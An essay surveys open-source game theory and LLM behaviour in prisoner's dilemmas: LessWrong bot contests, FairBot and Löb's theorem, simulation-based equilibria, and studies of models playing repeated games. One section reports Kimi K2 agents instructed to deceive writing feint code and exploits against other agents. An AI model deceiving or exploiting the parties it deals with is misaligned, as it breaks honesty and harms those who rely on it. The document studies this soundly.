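A 2020 contest on LessWrong showed what a disloyal member could do. Its organiser describes it in *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020) as a variation on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. On each turn, two programs each choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores its own number, and otherwise neither scores. The programs can average 2.5 each if one plays 2 while the other plays 3 and they swap every turn. The game is closer to bargaining than to a standard prisoner's dilemma, since the best reply to an opponent that always plays 3 is to play 2.

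The contest was an evolutionary tournament in which each entry started with 100 copies and every match lasted at least 100 turns. Programs could read their opponents' code. Two copies of the same program automatically received 2.5 points each per turn. The rules encouraged different players to coordinate, but a person who submitted several entries that coordinated with each other was considered to be cheating.

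A player called Vanilla_cabs organised a group that agreed to share most of its code. Each member's program checked that its opponent contained the shared code before cooperating with it as a clone. The clones became more aggressive towards outsiders as the rounds passed. The pact was due to expire in round 90, when each member's private code would take over. Two members had already made a secret pact within the group. A rival called Measure, quoted in lsusr's report on the first rounds, thought the group was "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium" and asked how surprised its members would be if someone got round the code check.

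A player called Multicore joined the group already planning to get around its check, which compared the text of the two programs, and spent more than eight hours looking for a flaw. Multicore eventually kept the shared text but turned much of it into a comment, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. Multicore's entry, EarlyBirdMimicBot, could therefore receive the clones' cooperation while following its own strategy against everyone else. Multicore designed it to keep cooperating with outsiders after the clones turned hostile.

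Multicore also persuaded two people who had no time to write a proper entry to submit helpers. A helper played 3 every turn unless its opponent opened with two 2s. Then it switched to 2 and let the opponent take 3. The ban on coordinating one's own entries did not apply because the helpers belonged to other people. Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot found the right opening by simulating a helper's replies to different moves. Multicore had meant it to exploit other simple programs in the same way, but its safety checks were so strict that it simulated only the helpers.

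Measure's program led for the first 20 rounds, and EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it in the next 20. All the other clones were extinct by round 49, long before their private code could run. EarlyBirdMimicBot's last rival died out in round 1208. In the comments on lsusr's concluding post, one member wrote that the group had probably been instrumental in Multicore's victory.

The clones' hostility to outsiders was probably a mistake for a group of their size. A player quoted in *The Darwin Game*, commenting on an unofficial run, said that without a critical mass, this hostility would hurt the clones more than their opponents. A prisoner's dilemma group with less than half the field has the same problem. EarlyBirdMimicBot avoided the problem by cooperating with both sides.

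An early lead also mattered. Once all the surviving programs cooperated, the most common one met its own copies most often and so gained the most from the automatic 2.5 points. This makes the effect of the betrayal hard to separate from those of the helpers and a good start. Results also varied across the unofficial runs, which had bugs in the game engine. EarlyBirdMimicBot again outcompeted the clones before round 90 in one run, but the clone group won another.

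## Do programs cooperate when they can read each other's code?

Programs in the Darwin Game could both read an opponent's code and respond to its earlier moves. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no earlier moves to respond to and no later round in which to punish defection. Cooperation can still be worthwhile if programs can read each other's code, because a program's move can then depend on what its opponent's code will do.

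### Program equilibrium

Suppose two people each submit a program to play one round of the dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. The two people are now playing a larger game, in which they choose programs instead of moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state the condition formally. For a pair of programs p and q, it amounts to

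U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′)

for all alternative programs p′ and q′, where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' payoffs.

Two copies of Always Defect meet this condition, because a program can do no better than defect against an opponent that ignores its code and always defects. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to, a result similar to the folk theorem for repeated games. In the dilemma, that lowest payoff is the 1 point each player gets for joint defection.

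The theorem allows unfair outcomes too. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first player averages 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against any program except the agreed one, so switching would leave the first player with at most 1 point.

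### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each, and a player who switches to a different program faces defection and earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. The program has to contain a description of its own code, which is possible through a standard programming trick called quining.

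*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz. The paper explains that CliqueBot's main weakness is that two people who have the same idea but write it differently will end up defecting against each other, even if the only difference is an extra space or writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". The programmers therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance. A list of other acceptable programs would help a little, but someone would still have to anticipate every program on it.

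### Proving that the opponent cooperates

A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof about what the opponent's code will do. In the simplest version, the program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it meets a copy of itself, both halves of the statement describe the same computation, so the statement is easy to prove, even if the copy's code contains extra spaces.

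LaVictoire and colleagues study FairBot, a program with a more demanding test. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent.

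Löb's theorem, a result in logic, proves that the programs cooperate. It applies to any formal system in which one can reason about whole numbers and about the system's own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Surprisingly, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that conditional for every P. Proving it for a false statement such as 0 = 1 would amount to proving that the system contains no contradictions, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

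The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then P". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This argument shows that if L has a proof, then P, which is L itself. So L does have a proof, and P follows.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

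1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove A and B separately.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. The system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

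The argument holds for two FairBots with different code, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot as described has unlimited time to search for a proof, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem holds for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are high enough.

The theorem can also produce defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more lenient than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with the two moves swapped. In both cases, the copies make the move they try to prove, because finding the proof causes them to make it.

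FairBot also cooperates with Always Cooperate, even though it could earn 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against Always Defect. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against Always Cooperate. The second proof requires a stronger system than ordinary arithmetic. To prove that FairBot defects against Always Defect, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that Always Defect cooperates. Ordinary arithmetic can't rule out such a false proof unless its own consistency is added as an assumption.

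Researchers disagree about whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that many things in the world behave like Always Cooperate without being anyone's strategy. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. Oesterheld replies on AXRP that the case is different when a strategist wrote the other program. Its author may have chosen at random between Always Cooperate and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with Always Cooperate. A program that defects against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. The best policy therefore depends on how likely it is that someone designed the opponent with such a test in mind.

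### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the resulting move. This fails when two such programs meet, because each simulation starts another, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, the program runs the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copies the resulting move.

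When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without running a simulation. Each program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate every time. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 99 if ε is 1% and 2 if ε is one third. A smaller ε therefore makes the programs slower, but a larger one makes them easier to exploit.

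Suppose the opponent always defects. With the usual payoffs, it earns 5 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise:

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than the 3 points for cooperation when ε is below one half. But an opponent that defects only some of the time may do better. Let q be the probability that it defects. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability c = 1 − (1 − ε)q. The move it copies comes from a separate simulation, so it does not reveal what the opponent will actually play. The opponent's expected payoff is

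(1 − q)·3c + q·(5c + 1 − c) = 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most one third, this never exceeds 3, so nobody gains by switching to another program. If ε is larger, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally. At ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that defects a sixth of the time earns about 3.02 points, while one that always defects earns only 2.6.

These limits match the two thresholds for Tit for Tat in the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the probability of another round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares the first round of a repeated game, when a player has no earlier moves to observe, with cooperating without looking. Oesterheld shows that any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program for a single round in this way, and that the program keeps properties of the strategy, such as how far opponents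 can exploit it.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and with the simpler program that proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The people who write these programs therefore do not need to agree on a method. Cooperation with PrudentBot is harder to achieve because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with Always Defect. A version of PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against Always Defect with near certainty will refuse to cooperate with the simulating program.

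### The 2013 contest

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a contest on LessWrong for programs that could read each other's code. Each program played a single round against every other and had ten seconds to choose a move. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each entrant could submit only one program, and the winner received half a bitcoin.

Mennen received 21 programs and ran the contest once. The top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Margaret Sy's winning program, which defected about 80% of the time, scored 39 points. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

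The contest was run only once, so luck had a large effect. Three people submitted Always Cooperate, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28 points. The spread among these three scores was wider than the gap between first and third place. One entrant then repeated the contest 100 times, and the rankings changed considerably.

| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | How the program played |
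|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with Always Cooperate, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Ran the opponent's code, but defected against everyone in the official run |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Random, about 80% defection |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | Ran the opponent's code and tried to trick others that did the same |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Random, 50% defection |
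| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Random, 50% defection |
| Always Cooperate (three entries) | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 | Ignored the opponent's code |

The random programs did well partly because a simulation could not reliably predict them. If an opponent ran Sy's program once, the simulation showed cooperation about a fifth of the time, but the program then chose its real move independently and usually defected. Against an opponent that copies the simulated move, however, Sy's program would average 1.2 points under the contest's payoffs, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. Random play could win only because so few of the other programs cooperated with one another.

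The contest looks no more cooperative in the reruns. The two programs with the highest averages defected against almost everyone and succeeded by exploiting the many programs that were too trusting. Always Cooperate averaged 26.1, which means that about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated with it, although they could see its code and could have defected safely.

### What went wrong

The time limit let entrants lower the scores of programs that ran their opponents' code. A program that failed to answer in time received the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. Quinn expected these opponents to defect anyway, in which case the delay would take a point from them without changing Quinn's score. This is useful when only first place wins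 a prize. Several programs used timers to stop any simulation that took too long.

Programming errors also affected the results. The entrant nshepperd wrote a variation on PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. HonoreDB hastily removed most of their program's features because of compatibility problems. Another entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with Always Defect and defected against itself, but did not bother to fix it. Few entrants seemed to know Scheme, the language the contest required, and some chose a very simple strategy for this reason.

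Even programs that worked were often based on wrong guesses about their opponents. The author of selbram's program had expected many more opponents that copied the result of a simulation. One person who submitted Always Cooperate had read the discussion before the contest and concluded that the others cared more about securing cooperation than about exploiting the gullible. Another who submitted it had tested it against copies of the strategies under discussion, and it did fairly well. But the discussion was not always reliable, as one entrant announced a program that cooperated only with those who would cooperate with Always Cooperate, then submitted one that defected against exactly those opponents.

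The more ambitious entrants made the mistake of concentrating on outwitting other sophisticated programs and giving less thought to programs that moved randomly or always cooperated. BloodyShrimp explained that some failures to exploit simple programs were a side effect of attempts to trick complex ones. Exploiting Always Cooperate also risked losing the cooperation of other programs, which could test for it.

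A later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market site, had similar problems. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and took part, recalls that programs had to be very short and that many searched the opponent's code for a phrase indicating that it would cooperate. A program can contain such a phrase and still defect. People could submit three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to use two programs to help the third and bet on the third, much as the Southampton teams had used followers.

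### Simulating the future in a repeated game

Simulation worked better in a 2014 LessWrong contest for the iterated game. Matches lasted exactly 100 rounds with the usual payoffs, and before each move a program could run its opponent to see how it would respond to a given history of moves. In each stage, all the remaining programs played one another, and the lowest scorers dropped out. The organiser ran the contest 1,000 times with the 11 programs submitted.

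A program that can simulate its opponent can punish a last-round defection in advance. One participant, lackofcheese, gave a simple example. The program defects for the rest of the match once either player has defected. In round 98 it also simulates the final two rounds, and if the opponent would defect in either of them, it defects immediately.

Against this program, defecting by round 98 gains 2 points at first but then loses at least 4. An opponent that plans to wait until round 99 or 100 to defect meets defection in all of the last three rounds. The best reply is therefore to cooperate throughout and earn 300 points. Two copies can simulate each other without creating an endless loop, because each simulation covers a later round and the number of rounds is finite.

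The three most successful programs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, usually tested whether an opponent would punish defection and cooperated if it would. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot each won or shared first place in 968 of the 1,000 runs, and in 963 of these they tied with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot cooperated with each other for all 100 rounds. Programs that cooperated to the end had done worse in the 2011 LessWrong contest, which did not allow simulation.

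Some programs still managed to defect at the end. TatForTit won the other 32 runs. It beat DavidMonRoBot by 300 points to 295 by defecting from round 99, and CheeseBot by 298 to 293 by defecting from round 98. Full cooperation would have given TatForTit 2 more points against CheeseBot and CheeseBot 7 more, so defecting in that match was worthwhile only because the contest rewarded finishing ahead.

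The contest is weaker evidence for the value of simulation than the results suggest. According to its author, DavidMonRoBot used its more elaborate strategy against only three opponents and played Tit for Tat against the others, so plain Tit for Tat might have done about as well. Simulation also does not guarantee a fair outcome. Lackofcheese described a pair of programs in which one exploits the other for 80 rounds and then lets itself be exploited for the last 20. The first scores 400 points and the second scores 100, but neither can gain by changing its behaviour, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

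### Why the equilibria are hard to reach

Even where cooperative equilibria exist, people have to find the programs that form them. Critch and colleagues argue that designers often cannot predict the outcome of even a single game between two programs whose code they know. If they can't, it makes little sense to assume that they are in equilibrium. For example, the trusting program defects against its own copy, though most people who wrote it would probably expect it to cooperate.

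Proof-based programs are also impractical to run. The ones that Critch and colleagues describe check every string of characters up to a certain length to see whether it is a valid proof. One of these programs cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with Always Defect because the proof is longer than that. It would find the proof with a limit of a billion characters, but no program could check all strings of that length in the ten seconds that the 2013 contest allowed.

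Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, three of which they adapted from entries in the 2013 contest. They worked out how each program would play against the others by proving theorems instead of running the code, and they checked the proofs by computer. For two pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

One of these pairs consists of a FairBot with limited search and DBot, a program from the contest that defects only against opponents that cooperate with Always Defect. FairBot does not cooperate with Always Defect, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot must prove that its own search would find no proof that Always Defect cooperates. This proof about its own search may be longer than FairBot's limit, in which case FairBot defects even though DBot cooperates.

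The eight programs have equilibria with full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues ran an evolutionary model from random starting populations. Every population ended in full cooperation when they assumed that the unsettled proofs were too long to find, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption.

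These populations had advantages that the 2013 entrants lacked. FairBot was available from the start, every program finished its calculations, and none of them moved at random. Programs that scored well could also spread over many generations, whereas the entrants had to choose once, without knowing which programs they would face. The results suggest that selection can favour cooperation once suitable programs exist, but they don't show that people would write those programs.

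Duclaux and colleagues also gave the programs incomplete information. Each program received a signal about which of the eight programs it faced, and cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing one it would normally cooperate with. Cooperation rose abruptly as the signals improved. When the required probability was 80% and the signals were based on how programs behaved, every population ended in mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but reached full cooperation if it removed 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

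This may help explain the contest results. Entrants could see all of an opponent's code, but a program that cannot predict what the code will do has only partial information. Nobody has measured how much of their opponents' behavior the 2013 programs could predict, so the comparison with these thresholds is only suggestive.

### Language models as programmers

Language models could remove some of these obstacles, since they can read unfamiliar code and write a reply to it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests how well models read such code. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs from the Axelrod library that play the iterated dilemma. The model must predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against Always Cooperate.

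Many of these programs have well-known names, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested versions without comments or recognisable program names, and versions in which random strings replaced every name in the code. The table shows some of the accuracy scores.

| Model and method | Original code | Program names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning in steps | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
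| GPT-4.1, reasoning in steps | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning in steps | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models followed the code's logic rather than relying mainly on names. They made more mistakes with programs that used randomness, as the simulating programs had in 2013. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But the task is easier than playing a game with visible code, because Always Cooperate ignores its opponent and the model never has to analyze a program that is also analyzing the model.

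Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and each agent wrote a new program before every match. From the second match on, it could first study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs also received the opponent's current code when they ran. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

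The agents played both the iterated dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours, one for each player. A player gains a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The instructions clearly affected the programs. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's code. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses, and only they often used feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Agents told only to maximise their payoff mixed defence with exploitation.

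Deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. All three types of agent tended to score best against cooperative agents, but the deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited them only moderately. One reason may be that the cooperative agents could study an exploitative program after each match and write a defence for the next.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match. After that they read it much less and relied on the moves played so far. In the dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat. The agents were still adapting, since more than 90% of the later programs showed some connection to the opponent's previous one. But the agents now read code between matches more than the programs read it during play. The resulting cooperation therefore owes more to ordinary reciprocity than to the methods of FairBot or CliqueBot,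 which don't depend on earlier moves.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores in an evolutionary model of the three types of agent. In the dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising agents always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. In a real program equilibrium, no other program could do better against the survivors, but the model compared only three sets of instructions, and the researchers did not search for a program that could do better.

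## How do language models play repeated dilemmas?

A language model can also play a game directly, without writing a program first. Before each move, the organiser sends the model a text prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model replies with its next move. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play short repeated games against one another, simple strategies and people. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but worse in games that require players to coordinate. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports an Axelrod-style tournament with 240 classical strategies, in which language models matched and sometimes outperformed the best of them. Scores alone do not show how the models choose their moves, or whether they would adjust if the rules changed.

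### Seven evolutionary tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments that mixed language models with classic programs. Six of them started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. The classic strategies included Tit for Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and a player that moves at random. Another, called Bayesian, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is most likely playing and chooses the best reply to it.

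Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every agent played one match against every other with the usual payoffs. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. No match went past 30 rounds, and the average lengths were about 9.6, 4 and 1.3 rounds. Strategies gained or lost copies between phases according to their average score per move.

The 20 agents in the seventh tournament were four copies each of Bayesian, the random player and three language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Across all seven tournaments, the language models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short reason for each. In the table, the older models are Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

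| Models and chance of ending | Final copies, Gemini | Final copies, OpenAI | Most common at the end | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay Lose-Shift, 6 | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat, 3 | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, 7 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer, 25% | 2 | 2 | No change | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer, 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini, 16 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
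| Newer, 10%, random player put back each phase | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat, 4 each | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Three companies, 10%, four copies each at the start | 6 | 3 | Gemini and Bayesian, 6 each | 92.5% | 95.7% |

The most dramatic result came from the tournament in which matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. With another round this unlikely, a player facing Tit for Tat can expect 5.33 points per match by always defecting and 4 by always cooperating. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and ended with two thirds of the population. The rest was Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. GPT-4o-mini was never the first to defect, and it was extinct by the third phase.

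The models survived in the longer matches, but survival was not very difficult. The researchers rounded to whole copies, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average strategy to gain one, or about 13% below it to lose one. With the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy, not even the random player. By points per move, the models ranked between fourth and ninth of the twelve strategies in the first six tournaments.

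Claude 3 Haiku grew from four copies to five in the seventh tournament and cooperated in 95.8% of its moves. It was the most forgiving of the three models, cooperating 62.6% of the time in the round after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies may be luck. The gap between 2.2% and 95.7% cooperation is too large to be luck, but it comes from two models and one prompt. All five models were small and were released between 2023 and 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

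### Reasoning or recall?

Language models are trained on text that includes the literature on Axelrod's tournaments. A model that cooperates first and retaliates may therefore be working out a good move or reproducing Tit for Tat from its training text.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reason. A model could not have learned from any published tournament how to play against other language models in matches of random length. The models also played very differently from one another, although all of them had presumably learned from the same literature. The reasons the models wrote fit their moves. In a sample of these reasons, OpenAI's models retaliated against a defection 76.2% of the time when they discussed the opponent's behaviour, and never when they did not.

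The models' mistakes are the most interesting evidence about whether their written reasoning affects their moves. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that it could expect four rounds, but the correct figure is 1.33. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament, and this suggests that the calculation affected the move. In another match, an OpenAI model's opponent had just defected, but the model wrote that both players had always cooperated, and it cooperated again.

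Each of these arguments has a weakness. A model can apply familiar advice to a new match. "Cooperate with those who cooperate" works against most of the classic strategies, and "defect if there is probably no next round" is the textbook answer for the 75% condition. Companies also train their models differently after the initial training on text, which could give each model its own habits without any reasoning about the game. GPT-4o-mini's play looks more like a habit than a calculation, since it hardly changed when the matches became much shorter.

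The written reasons are also hard to interpret. In the explanation with the mistaken calculation, Gemini also recommended Tit for Tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", so that decision involved both arithmetic and recall. The OpenAI model that misread the history usually cooperated anyway. A stronger test would be to alter the reasons and see whether the moves changed, but Payne and Alloui-Cros only looked for correlations. They had two other language models label the sample, and the two applied different standards for what counted as discussing the opponent.

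### Hiding the game

Another way to test for recall is to make the game harder to recognise. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did not name the prisoner's dilemma in their prompts and called the two moves L and R. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers gave them a complete strategy for each model, so they could work out how it would do against any opponent.

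With the usual payoffs, all five models always continued to cooperate after joint cooperation, but they differed in how they responded to defection:

- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after its opponent had exploited it. Researchers call this strategy Forgiver.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro played roughly like Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but it cooperated only 42% of the time after joint defection.
- GPT-4o played Grim.
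- GPT-5 was between Forgiver and Win-Stay Lose-Shift.
- Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, resembled Generous Tit for Tat and forgave 26% of the defections that exploited it.

None of the models played Tit for Tat, so they were not simply repeating the most famous strategy. But all five strategies resemble others in the literature, and the models could have recognized the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Pal and colleagues therefore also asked for moves based on the last two rounds, for which there are far fewer published strategies to copy. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate fully with their own copies and form a Nash equilibrium, but Gemini and Llama did not.

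Changing the payoffs also gave mixed results. Pal and colleagues fixed the payoffs at 10 points for joint cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. They then raised the payoff for joint defection from 0 to 10, while raising the payoff for defecting alone from 10 to 20 in step. As expected, most models cooperated less as the payoffs for defection rose. GPT-5 came close to always defecting at the highest setting. Claude played Forgiver at every setting except the highest, where it switched to Tit for Tat.

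Claude also kept playing Forgiver when the chance of the match ending rose from 1% to 50% a round. This was a mistake, because Forgiver is easy to exploit in short matches. An opponent that always defects against it earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, and so on. In an endless match this averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation, so defecting gains nothing. But when a match can end after any round, it may end after the defector gets the 5 and before it gets the 1. With a 50% chance of ending each round, the defector can expect 7.33 points in total and a cooperator only 6. Gemini and GPT-5 did cooperate less as the ending became more likely, but their strategies were not equilibria either.

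Adding a single sentence to the prompt could affect play more than these rule changes. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to always or almost always defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros had also told their models to maximise their total scores, yet those models mostly cooperated when matches were long. The two studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell which difference led to the different results.

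Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, disguised by using arbitrary letters for the options. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat. They behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

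Affonso's results also show that a company's apparent style can change quickly. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini played ruthlessly and OpenAI's models were trusting. In Affonso's games, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, while it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The fall is partly due to the choice of OpenAI models, which are among the company's smallest. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

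The models also differed in the last round of a game with a known length of ten rounds, when no punishment could follow. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half its moves in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, while people usually do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have applied the argument for defecting at the end. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, which also had a known ending, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier.

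### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

Since late 2024, many developers have released reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this reasoning makes models less cooperative. They used a public goods game, a group dilemma in which four players each have 100 points and either keep them or contribute them to a common project. The organiser doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the four, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, although the group gains 100.

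GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when Li and Shirado made it write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced contributions by more than half. However, the content of the steps may have pushed it towards defection, since in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

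Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The models played each game once per trial. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
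| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison, but some comparisons are more informative than others. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, so other differences in their training could explain part of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids this problem because it is one model with reasoning switched off or on, but its cooperation barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, so its cooperation had little room to fall.

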